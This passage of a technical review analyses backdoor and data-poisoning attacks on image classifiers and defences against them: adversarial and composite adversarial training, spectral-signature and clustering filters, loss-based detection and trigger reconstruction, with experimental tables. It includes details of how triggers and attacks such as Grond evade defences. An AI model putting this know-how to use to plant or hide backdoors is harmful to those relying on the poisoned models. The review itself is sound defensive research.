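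The proof relies on a conflict between the labels of clean and poisoned images. The attacker labels a truck with the trigger as "bird", but the defender's search also adds the trigger to clean trucks, which keep the label "truck". No classifier can fit both labels, so it can't have both the backdoor and a low training loss.

Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST with dirty labels and an "X" in the top-left corner that changed pixel values by at most 0.3, the same limit used for perturbations in adversarial training. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 100% of images under standard training and 0% under adversarial training. Even at 30%, it succeeded on only 5% after adversarial training, and the results were similar for all ten target digits. The robust training loss rose from 0.09 without poison to 0.13 at a rate of 5%, 0.24 at 15% and 0.41 at 30%. These increases are close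 to the share of poisoned images, which would be consistent with the network not learning them. A small attack would be hard to detect from the loss, since the estimate could be off by about 0.02.

Weng and colleagues used the same dataset and budget, and the success rate rose by 50 points. Their attack differed in using clean labels and a sticker that replaced pixels outright instead of staying within the budget. The theorem assumes that the defender's search covers every trigger the attacker might use, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a trigger outside the budget. It also doesn't imply that adversarial training would make such a trigger more effective.

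*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) comes closer to the mechanism with a simple model of a neuron that can learn new features. Poisoned data turn this neuron into a detector for the trigger, and for small poisoning rates the detector's strength β follows

$$|\beta| \propto \pi A^2$$

where π is the poisoning rate and A is the size of the change that the trigger makes. If the neuron can't learn new features, no detector forms.

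A rough extrapolation to adversarial training assumes that PGD weakens the trigger by 8 units in every training image. A 255-unit change then shrinks to 247 and the detector loses about 6% of its strength, while a 12-unit change shrinks to 4 and the detector loses eight-ninths. This matches the contrast between stickers and faint patterns, but the formula is for training without perturbations. It also omits the competing features that adversarial training weakens, which are central to Weng and colleagues' explanation.

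A more general result sounds like a proof of the trade-off but is about something else. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things:

- a watermark, here a backdoor that the model's maker can use to prove ownership and that an opponent with limited computing power can't remove;
- an adversarial defence, which trains an accurate model and either answers an attacker's inputs correctly or notices the attack;
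- a transferable attack, a set of inputs that look ordinary but fool every model an opponent could train with the available resources.

The proof uses a game between someone who plants a watermark and someone who tries to remove it. A good enough removal strategy can be turned into an adversarial defence. If no such strategy exists, either the watermark survives attempts to remove it or its test inputs would fool any model, even one without the watermark.

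The theorem guarantees at least one of the three but allows several. Głuch and colleagues construct a task that has both a watermark and an adversarial defence, so making a model robust doesn't necessarily open it to backdoors. Their result depends on the task and on each side's computing power, and doesn't involve PGD, a perturbation budget or poisoned training data. The watermark's inputs must also be indistinguishable from ordinary data, which excludes triggers such as a sticker in the corner of an image. Głuch and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues' trade-off as an experimental observation, and their theorem neither confirms nor refutes it.

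### Later experiments

More recent experiments confirm that backdoors can survive adversarial training, though they do not repeat the clean-label comparison. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested an attack called Grond on three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy considerably but did not lower the attack success rate, even though Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation.

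This seems to conflict with the idea that adversarial training removes faint triggers. Soremekun and colleagues also used a faint pattern made by an adversarial attack, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell by 30 points. The two attacks build the trigger and implant the backdoor differently, so faintness alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) used a whole category of pictures from outside CIFAR-10 as the trigger, instead of an added pattern. The poisoned model assigns these pictures to one of its ten classes. The paper adversarially trained models with perturbation budgets of 4 and 8, and generated images made up 70% of each training batch. The attack success rate was still close to the models' accuracy on ordinary images. A perturbation of 8 units rarely turns one kind of object into another, so it isn't obvious how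 adversarial training could stop a model from learning this kind of backdoor.

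## Adversarial training as a way to keep a backdoor out

Adversarial training should block a backdoor if its perturbations can either remove the trigger from poisoned images or imitate it in clean ones. If PGD removes the trigger from a poisoned picture labelled "bird", the network has no trigger to associate with that label. The network also learns that the pattern doesn't mean "bird" when a perturbation adds it to a picture of a truck that is still labelled "truck", as in Manoj and Blum's proof.

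### How much of a trigger a perturbation can reach

If the pixel values in a photograph are spread evenly from 0 to 255, a black or white patch pixel differs from the pixel it replaces by about 128 units on average. With a budget of 8 units, PGD can undo or copy only about 6% of that change.

A blend with α = 0.1 moves every pixel a tenth of the way towards a second picture. If that picture's values are also evenly spread, the two pictures differ by 85 units on average, so the blend changes values by 8.5 on average. A budget of 8 covers 94% of that change. Pixel values in real photographs are less evenly spread, but the difference between 6% and 94% is too large for this to matter much.

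Moving pixels can damage a patch far more than changing their values. The spatial perturbations of Gao and colleagues slightly shift, stretch or tilt the whole image, and the budget limits each parameter of the transformation. If positions run from −1 to 1 across a 32-pixel image, as is common, a budget of 0.025 allows a shift of 0.4 pixels. A sideways shift of that size makes each new pixel a blend of two old neighbours. In a row of alternating black and white pixels, the values 0 and 255 become 102 and 153, so the contrast falls from 255 to 51. Shifting a checkerboard by 0.4 pixels both sideways and down would reduce its contrast to about 10.

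Standard training on CIFAR-10 often includes random shifts too, but these are usually by whole pixels and leave the pattern intact. A cartoon blended over the whole image should also survive a small shift, because its shapes are many pixels wide.

### Four kinds of perturbation, four attacks

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They compared four kinds of perturbation:

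- per-pixel changes, with budgets from 4 to 16;
- changes with a limit on their overall size;
- spatial changes, with budgets from 0.025 to 0.1;
- perceptual changes, with a limit on how much they alter a network's internal activations, which stands in for how different two images look to a person.

Two of the attacks used patches with clean labels. One added a plain 3 × 3 checkerboard, and the other, from Turner and colleagues, distorted the images and placed a trigger in all four corners. The other two attacks used dirty labels with triggers that covered the whole image, either a blended Hello Kitty picture or WaNet's slight warp. On CIFAR-10, the poisoning rate was 0.5% for the patches and 5% for the whole-image triggers.

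With per-pixel adversarial training, the checkerboard trigger's attack success rate rose with the perturbation budget, reaching 100% at a budget of about 12, where clean accuracy was around 80%. At a budget of 16, the success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial adversarial training stopped the patch trigger at the smallest budget, with clean accuracy around 85%.

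The results were reversed when the trigger was a blended picture. Per-pixel training with a budget of 4 nearly eliminated the backdoor, while spatial training failed even with a budget of 0.1. WaNet was the easiest attack to stop, and per-pixel, spatial and perceptual training all worked against it. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

Finding adversarial perturbations takes a lot of computation, while generating random ones takes almost none, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether training on randomly perturbed images would protect as well. The table shows the random perturbation that gave about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training.

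| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, standard | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Checkerboard, spatial adversarial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard, random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended picture, standard | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture, per-pixel adversarial, budget 4 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended picture, random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

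Random perturbations also weakened the backdoors, but much less, so the loss of clean accuracy cannot explain most of the protection. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues changed every pixel value by 16 units up or down at random. The backdoor triggered by a blended picture still worked on 30.96% of images, at about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training with a budget of 4. The direction of the change evidently matters as well as its size.

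The table's 100% figure for the checkerboard under standard training is odd because the experiment's settings specify clean labels, and a plain clean-label patch rarely scores that high. This comparison may have used dirty labels instead, which would make the result for spatial training more impressive.

The journal version also tested the limits of this protection. Small spatial budgets were enough against clean-label patches. Dirty-label patches required a budget of 0.075, and even that failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images. Per-pixel training with a budget of 8 almost eliminated blends with α up to 0.15 and greatly weakened one with α = 0.2. By the estimate above, blends with α = 0.15 and 0.2 change a typical value by about 13 and 17 units, so a budget of about half the trigger's size seems to be enough. Stopping a faint wave pattern over the whole image required a budget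 of 12, which left a clean accuracy of about 78%.

### Why a budget of 16 gave opposite results

Weng and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16, and their sticker attack still succeeded on 100% of images. Both experiments used clean labels and a 3 × 3 patch but differed in several other ways.

| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 0.5% |
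| Network | ResNet-32 with few filters per layer | ResNet-18, which is much wider |
| Clean accuracy at a budget of 16 | 62.8% | about 70% |
| Attack success rate at a budget of 16 | 100% | close to 0% |

The poisoning rate is the most likely explanation. If both rates are shares of the whole training set, Weng and colleagues put the trigger on 2,500 images, or half of the target class, and Gao and colleagues on only 250. A network that has become poor at recognising birds gains a lot from a trigger that appears on half of the bird images, but little from one that appears on a twentieth of them. Relying on the trigger can also cause errors during training, because PGD can then push clean images of other classes towards whatever the network treats as the trigger.

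However, if Weng and colleagues' 5% is a share of the target class, both teams poisoned 250 images, and the explanation must be the network, the trigger's appearance or the details of training. Varying the poisoning rate at a budget of 16 would be the obvious way to settle the question, but neither team did this.

It is also unclear why the attack collapsed. With a budget of 16, PGD can reduce the contrast between black and white only from 255 to 223, which leaves the patch almost intact. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues found nearly the same success rate with a budget of 16 as with 8, with no sign of a collapse. Gao and colleagues are right that the effect of adversarial training depends on the budget. But the collapse has little practical value as a defence, because spatial training stopped the same kind of patch with about 14 points more clean accuracy.

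### Composite adversarial training

A defender doesn't know in advance whether the trigger is a patch or a whole-image pattern. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of perturbation that had worked, in a method they call composite adversarial training:

1. Take a training image with the label it came with, whether or not that label is right.
2. Search for a per-pixel change with a budget of 2 and a spatial change with a budget of 0.025 that make the network's loss as large as possible.
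3. Apply both changes to the image, and update the network so that it assigns the original label to the result.
4. Repeat the search against the updated network the next time the image comes up.

The defender needs no trusted images and doesn't have to identify the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues compared the method with four other defences. Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation repair a trained model and require clean images. DPSGD clips the training updates and adds noise to them to limit the influence of individual images. Anti-backdoor learning uses the training loss to pick out suspicious images early in training, then makes the network unlearn them.

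The averages below cover seven attacks: three dirty-label attacks with small patches, Turner and colleagues' attack, two blending attacks and WaNet. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41%, 97.24% | 75.89%, 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17%, 79.00% | 60.29%, 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20%, 7.77% | 61.80%, 20.80% |
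| DPSGD | 70.74%, 75.51% | 23.24%, 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48%, 61.16% | 64.32%, 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60%, 2.44% | 56.18%, 5.46% |

On CIFAR-10, composite training removed almost all of the backdoor's effect. A classifier with 81.6% clean accuracy misclassifies 18.4% of images. If it spread these errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 2% of images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives less than 0.5%, and attack success stayed above that, so some of the effect survived. Most of it came from the attack that blends images with a random pattern, which still succeeded on 22.88% of images. Fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning both reduced that attack's success rate to below 1%.

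Composite training was also the most consistent method. On CIFAR-10 alone, the results of anti-backdoor learning ranged from stopping an attack completely to leaving an attack success rate of 98.83%. But Gao and colleagues changed its loss threshold to improve detection, so it might do better with more tuning.

The main disadvantage is that clean accuracy falls by nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Even if every triggered image that escapes the target class were labeled correctly, the CIFAR-10 network would make fewer errors overall only if more than about one in eight images carried a trigger. Neural attention distillation lost half as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stopped most attacks, so a defender with some trusted images might prefer it.

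Both per-pixel and spatial perturbations were necessary. Per-pixel training alone did not stop the checkerboard backdoor, and with spatial training alone the blended-picture backdoor still succeeded about 80% of the time. Perceptual perturbations, or ones with an overall limit, could replace the per-pixel ones as long as the spatial ones stayed. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues found that mixing a little random perturbation into the adversarial one raised clean accuracy while still suppressing the backdoor.

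### Attackers who expect the defence

An attacker who knows that the victim uses adversarial training can design an attack with that in mind, as Gao and colleagues tried to do. In their attack, the attacker faintly alters 1% of the training images so that the trained network will react to a trigger that none of those images contains.

To find the changes, the attacker trains a copy of the victim's network. During training, each altered image pushes the network's parameters in a certain direction. The attacker adjusts the images until this direction matches the one that would make the network assign triggered images to the target class. The search takes 250 steps, during which the attacker adversarially retrains the copy several times.

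| Limit on the attacker's changes | Attack success rate, standard training | Attack success rate, adversarial training (budget 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack failed against adversarial training at every limit, but this is weak evidence that the defence can withstand a determined attacker. Even under standard training, the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was too hard. They also tested the attack against per-pixel training rather than the composite method. At the same budget of 8, Weng and colleagues' plain sticker, which required no optimisation, succeeded on 99.9% of images. An attacker would do better to choose a trigger outside the range of the training perturbations.

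Grond, the attack that survived adversarial training on CIFAR-10, assumes a stronger attacker who also controls the training process. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, most backdoors depend on a few prominent neurons. Grond spreads the backdoor across the network by repeatedly pruning such neurons while implanting it. This may be why its faint trigger still worked, even though PGD should be able to imitate it.

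### Training on simulated attacks

A developer can simulate the poisoning itself instead of adapting a defence designed for another problem. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) split each small batch of training images at random into "poisons" and "targets". They use a short search to alter the poisons so that training on them would make the current network misclassify the targets. They then train the network on both groups with their original labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

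Most of their experiments tested targeted poisoning, where the attacker tries to make the network misclassify one particular image and needs no trigger. The poisoned images contain only faint changes, up to 16 units per pixel value, so ordinary adversarial training should work well, and it did. In one CIFAR-10 experiment that trained only the network's last layer on the poisoned data, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence and in one of 20 with adversarial training.

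Adversarial training again lowered clean accuracy, from 92.0% to 77.8% at a budget of 8 and to 59.0% at 16. Training on simulated poisons kept clean accuracy at 88.6% and let two of 20 attacks succeed, which is too close to adversarial training's one in 20 to show which defence blocks more attacks. Geiping and colleagues also found that an attacker could overcome ordinary adversarial training by adding adversarial noise while preparing the poisons, but only when the training budget was smaller than the attacker's own limit.

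The backdoor attack put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which is half of the target class. The trigger was either a random pattern of black, white and coloured pixels or a small Firefox logo. The defence imitated the attack by pasting other patches into the images during training, and it required no knowledge of the trigger or the target class.

| Patches used in the defence | Attack success, noise trigger | Attack success, logo trigger |
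|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Larger random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Optimised to cause the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

These results support the idea that a defence has to imitate the trigger. Training with noise patches protected fairly well against a noise trigger but poorly against a logo. Training with pieces of real photographs, which vary much more, worked about equally well against both. It lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did not lengthen training.

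The optimised patches barely helped and took six hours rather than 20 minutes, although they should have been the strongest defence because they are closest to the worst-case search in adversarial training. Finding the worst patch is hard, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that their search may have used the wrong objective, or that it should have optimised the patch's shape and position as well.

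CutMix, which pastes in pieces of other images, still let a quarter of the attacks succeed. Gao and colleagues found that it weakened clean-label patches but worked poorly against dirty-label ones, whereas spatial adversarial training could handle both. Geiping and colleagues did not try ordinary adversarial training against patches, so their experiments don't directly test Weng and colleagues' finding that it strengthens patch backdoors.

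### Larger images

Gao and colleagues tested only 32 × 32 images, and spatial training may work less well on larger ones. If it works mainly by blurring the checkerboard, as the calculation above suggests, it depends on the squares being one pixel wide. In a 224-pixel ImageNet image, the same checkerboard might cover 21 × 21 pixels, with squares 7 pixels wide. A budget of 0.025 would then shift the pattern by about 3 pixels and leave most of each square intact. A larger budget might help, but it would probably reduce clean accuracy further.

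The poisoning rates don't apply to ImageNet either. Gao and colleagues' clean-label rate of 0.5% would be impossible there, because 0.5% of the training set is about five times as many images as the target class contains.

A defence that works in one setting may not work equally well in another. *SoK* describes more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in which a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack.

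Some newer defences also act during training but do not perturb the images adversarially. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network that learns the trigger quickly, so that the main branch doesn't learn it. On three vision transformers, this reduced the attack success rate of a patch trigger to about 1% or less, with little loss of clean accuracy. But the networks had been trained on clean data before the attack, which makes it easier to separate ordinary knowledge from the backdoor. The experiments also used a poisoning rate of 10% instead of 1%, because the weaker attack failed on the two smaller transformers even without a defence.

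## Finding the poisoned images in the training set

Composite adversarial training leaves the poisoned images in the data and tries to stop the network from learning the trigger. A defender can instead try to find and delete those images. Searching for mislabelled images won't work against clean-label poisoning, so many filters train a first network on the suspect data and compare its responses to images of the same class.

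### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that searches for outliers among a network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute for each image. It has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the images, including any poisoned ones.
2. Take the images labelled as one class and record each image's activations R(x) in a late layer.
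3. Subtract the class average R̄, and find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
4. Give each image an outlier score, which is its squared distance from the average in that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the images with the highest scores. If the attacker could have poisoned at most k images, remove 1.5 × k.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

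Suppose the class "bird" has 5,000 clean images with values between −2 and 2 in direction v, and 250 poisoned images with values near 10. The average is about 0.5, so a poisoned image scores about 90 and a clean image scores at most about 6. Removing the 375 highest-scoring images deletes all 250 poisoned images and 125 clean ones.

Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups if

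$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of the clean and poisoned images, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In this formula, ε is the poisoned share of the class, not the perturbation budget, and it must be below one half. If the attacker has poisoned 5% of the class, the two averages must be about 11σ apart. The filter may also work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

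The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images. Tran and colleagues explain that training amplifies anything that helps predict the label, including the trigger. The filter therefore depends on what the network has learned, which is why adversarial training could help or harm it.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with standard training, dirty labels and triggers of one or a few pixels. In their eight main attacks with 250 poisoned images, the filter caught all the poisoned images in four cases and missed 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the filter removed 375 images from each of the ten classes. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied.

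### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, uses the same kind of activations but splits the images in each class into two groups by similarity instead of ranking them. If a class contains real birds and trucks with a trigger, one group should contain the birds and the other the trucks. A person or a program then decides whether either group looks suspicious and, if so, deletes that whole group.

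This method doesn't require an estimate of how many images the attacker poisoned. But it produces two groups even when a class is clean, so a defender who wrongly judges one of them to be poisoned can remove a large part of the class.

### Both filters under standard and adversarial training

Weng and colleagues tested both filters against their sticker trigger under conditions that favored the filters. They assumed the defender knew the target class, and for activation clustering they always removed the group with more poisoned images. Their "detection rate" is the share of poisoned images among all the images removed.

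| Network and poison | Filter | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, dirty labels | Spectral signatures | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| | Activation clustering | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, clean labels | Spectral signatures | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| | Activation clustering | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |
| ImageNet, standard, dirty labels | Spectral signatures | 100% | 84.6% | 100% |
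| | Activation clustering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarial, clean labels | Spectral signatures | 50.5% | 13.1% | 9.23% |
| | Activation clustering | 47.8% | 9.67% | 3.72% |

They then trained new networks on the filtered data. These are the attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Network and poison | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
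| CIFAR-10, standard, dirty labels | 100% | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, clean labels | 99.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet, standard, dirty labels | 98.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial, clean labels | 65.4% | 58.7% | 11.9% |

The fall to 11.9% is misleading, because the filter had removed so many good images that the network rarely predicted the target class.

The spectral filter also failed to protect the standard CIFAR-10 network, even though it detected 81.6% of the poisoned images. If it removed 2,500 images, 460 of the 2,500 poisoned ones were still in the data. Tran and colleagues had needed only 250 for a successful attack, so a filter can find most of the poisoned images and still leave the backdoor almost intact.

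### What random removal would score

At a poisoning rate of 5%, a detection rate of 50% is no better than chance. The 2,500 clean-label poisoned images make up half of CIFAR-10's target class, so a defender who deleted images from that class at random would score 50%. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, random deletion would score 10% and 5%.

The filters' results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are almost exactly at chance level, though Weng and colleagues describe the detection rate as "degraded".

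The ImageNet poisoning rates cannot be shares of the whole training set, but the detection rates suggest how many images were poisoned. The spectral filter's detection rate of 9.23% equals 6 images out of 65, and its 13.1% equals 17 out of 130. A typical ImageNet class has 1,300 images, so 65 images are 5% of a class and 130 are 10%. The poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% therefore seem to mean 5% and 10% of the target class, as they do on CIFAR-10, and the "5%" rate seems to mean half of the class, or about 650 images.

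The drop in accuracy on the target class supports this reading. After the removal, the network recognised only 8% of the class, down from 38%. If "5%" meant only 65 poisoned images, a removed group that was 47.8% poison could have contained at most 136 images, and losing so few would hardly cause such a large drop.

On this reading, the chance levels for ImageNet are also 50%, 10% and 5%. The 9.23% result is the furthest above chance in relative terms, but random removal would find 6 or more of the 65 poisoned images about one time in ten. The ImageNet results therefore show no clear sign of detection either.

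At the 5% rate, the spectral filter would have failed even if the clean and poisoned images had been perfectly separated. Suppose 2,500 clean birds have values near 0 in direction v and 2,500 poisoned birds have values near 10. The average is 5, so every image scores about 25, and the filter can't use the scores to separate the groups. This is why the proof requires the poisoned share to be below one half. Only the two lower rates are a real test of this filter. Clustering would have worked if the groups had been separated, so its 48.2% suggests that the activations were mixed.

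With dirty labels, the chance levels are slightly different because the poisoned images join the target class from other classes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the class grows to 7,500 images, a third of which are poisoned. At 1% and 0.5%, random removal would score about 9% and 5%. The standard CIFAR-10 results are better than chance at the two higher rates, but at 0.5% both filters fail here too.

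This last failure is surprising for spectral signatures. A rate of 0.5% is 250 images, the same number that Tran and colleagues used with dirty labels and a network of the same size. Their filter found at least 193 of the 250 in the main experiments, while a detection rate of 2.4% is 6. The triggers and filters both differed. Weng and colleagues describe using independent component analysis, which splits the activations into statistically independent signals, instead of the direction of greatest variance. They also seem to have removed only as many images as the attacker had poisoned, not 1.5 times as many. This filter may be weaker, in which case the original might also do better on an adversarially trained network.

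### Clean labels or adversarial training?

Weng and colleagues changed both the training method and the labels, so half of the possible combinations are missing.

| | Dirty labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Mostly better than chance | Not reported |
| Adversarial training | Not reported | No better than chance |

Clean labels could explain the failure even if adversarial training had no effect. An image of a truck with a sticker, labeled "bird", activates both truck and sticker features, so it differs from unmodified bird images in two ways, whereas an image of a bird with a sticker differs only by the sticker.

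*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provides some evidence for this explanation. Its poisoned images are correctly labelled and show no visible trigger, and the experiment did not involve adversarial training. The target class had 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones, and the spectral filter was set to remove 135. Random removal would have caught about 17 poisoned images. The filter caught no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and almost half of them for one pair. However, this attack was designed to make poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network, so images poisoned with a plain sticker might be easier to find.

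Two more experiments would separate the effect of the labels from that of adversarial training. One would filter clean-label poison with a standard network, and the other would filter dirty-label poison with an adversarially trained one. If only the second worked, the labels would be the cause, while success in only the first would point to adversarial training.

The clean-label experiment needs a standard network in which the backdoor works, and Weng and colleagues already had one. In their test of certified training, a clean-label sticker on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images worked well under both standard and robust training. Comparing the filters on these two networks would have varied only the training method. Poisoned images would also have made up 5% of their class, well below the share at which the spectral filter fails.

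The effect of adversarial training on finding poisoned images is hard to predict. If training amplifies whatever features predict the label, an adversarially trained network might rely heavily on a backdoor trigger such as a sticker, which might make the poisoned images easier to find.

### High loss as a warning sign

By Manoj and Blum's theorem, adversarial training will either block a backdoor or expose the poisoning through a high loss. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

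- There are two classes, and the attacker's images all carry the wrong label.
- The defender knows the full set of triggers the attacker might use, and none of them changes an image's true class.
- Some classifier of the chosen type labels all ordinary images correctly, with or without these triggers.
- The defender can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss on the training set.

The number of training images required is at most of the order

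$$n = O\!\left(\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where V measures how flexible the classifier is under worst-case triggers, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and ε is here the acceptable error rate. Halving the acceptable error quadruples this number. With this much data, a low worst-case loss on the training set implies a low worst-case loss on new images. A backdoor would make the loss on new triggered images high, so a classifier with a low loss cannot have one.

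Neural networks don't clearly satisfy these assumptions, and PGD only approximates the worst case. In Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment, the robust training loss still rose with the amount of poison, but the share of training images that the network misclassified without any perturbation was an even clearer signal.

| Poisoned share of MNIST training set | Training error, standard | Training error, adversarial |
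|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 1% | 7% |
| 15% | 1% | 17% |
| 20% | 1% | 22% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% |

The standard network learned the wrong labels along with the right ones, so its training error did not reveal the poisoning. The adversarially trained network's error rose by almost exactly the fraction of training images that were poisoned.

A high loss shows that something is wrong with the dataset, but not which images to delete. For that, Manoj and Blum describe a second procedure:

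1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Let each classifier label the half it was not trained on.
4. Delete every image whose given label differs from the classifier's answer.

They prove that this works if at most a sixth of the images are poisoned and the training method can tolerate twice that share. They also prove a converse, that a good enough filter makes it possible to train a robust classifier. Under their assumptions, finding the poisoned images is therefore nearly the same problem as training a classifier that resists them.

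The MNIST experiment did not include this filter, but its results allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. If 50 of 1,000 images were poisoned, a robust classifier would reject nearly all 50. It misclassifies about 3% of clean test images, so it would also reject about 29 of the 950 clean ones. The detection rate would be about 64%, compared with 5% for random removal.

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier with 80% clean accuracy would reject 190 clean images along with the 50 poisoned ones. The detection rate would fall to 21%, and the defender would lose a fifth of the clean data, mostly difficult examples. A warning based on the loss would also be less reliable, because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks make many errors even without poison, and the defender may not know how many to expect.

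These results don't conflict with Weng and colleagues' findings. The poisoned images in that study had correct labels, so recognising the images properly would not lead a classifier to reject them.

### Filtering with a standard network, then training adversarially

The network that filters the data doesn't have to be the one the defender wants to use. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, filter with a standard network and then train a new one adversarially:

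1. Train a standard network on all the images for 20 rounds.
2. Perturb every training image with a budget of only 2, using five gradient steps.
3. Remove the images that still have a low loss, with a threshold chosen automatically to separate low losses from high ones.
4. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8.

The filter relies on a weakness of standard training, which is that a tiny perturbation makes the network misclassify most clean images. The perturbation barely changes a patch trigger, so the network's prediction for an image with one stays the same. An adversarially trained network would probably be a worse filter, because its predictions for many clean images would also stay the same.

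Faint triggers that cover the whole image pass through the filter, because a small perturbation can overcome them too. But adversarial training tends to suppress this kind of trigger. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with attack success rates in the last two columns.

| Attack | Poisoned share before and after filtering | Adversarial training alone | Filter, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
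| Patch, dirty labels | 10% → 0.13% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| Patch on distorted images, clean labels | 5% → 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Pattern that varies with the image, dirty labels | 10% → 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended picture, dirty labels | 10% → 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| WaNet, dirty labels | 10% → 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

Averaged over seven attacks, clean accuracy was 82.9% with the filter and 83.4% without it.

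The clean-label result is the most relevant to Weng and colleagues' tests. In both cases half of the target class was poisoned, but this filter found nearly every poisoned image without knowing the target class. It removed about 15% of the training set, and a third of the removed images were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Clean labels therefore don't make a patch undetectable. But this test used Turner and colleagues' stronger version of the attack, and a plain sticker might be harder to detect.

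Adversarial training also made the filter's mistakes less harmful. For the pattern that varies with the image, the filter missed about 130 poisoned images. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate was 99.93% with standard training but only 6.88% with adversarial training.

Their experiments also support Manoj and Blum's argument about loss. During adversarial training on data with a blended trigger, the loss on the poisoned images stayed high while the network learned the clean ones. Many other filters instead use the loss under standard training, on the assumption that the network learns poisoned images unusually fast. For a patch trigger, Zhao and Wressnegger found a gap in this loss between poisoned and clean images at a poisoning rate of 10% but not at 1%. The gap in loss after a small perturbation was visible at both rates.

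The filter can discard a lot of clean data. On an unpoisoned German traffic sign dataset, it removed half of the images, and clean accuracy after adversarial training fell from 89.3% to 87.4%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it removed a tenth of the images.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) starts with a backdoored model and trains it on its own adversarial examples, which first weakens the backdoor and then makes the model robust to adversarial attacks. The method also identifies poisoned images in the process, so the defender's extra data doesn't have to be completely clean.

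## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

A customer who receives a finished network has no training images to filter, but can search the network itself for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to do this with only the network and some clean, correctly labelled images. The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Normally, it takes a large change to the photographs to make a network classify them all as birds. If a 3 × 3 patch is enough, a search for the smallest effective change should find one of about nine pixels.

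### How Neural Cleanse works

For each class c, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern t that send all images to that class. They alter an image in the same way as an attacker's patch, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1:

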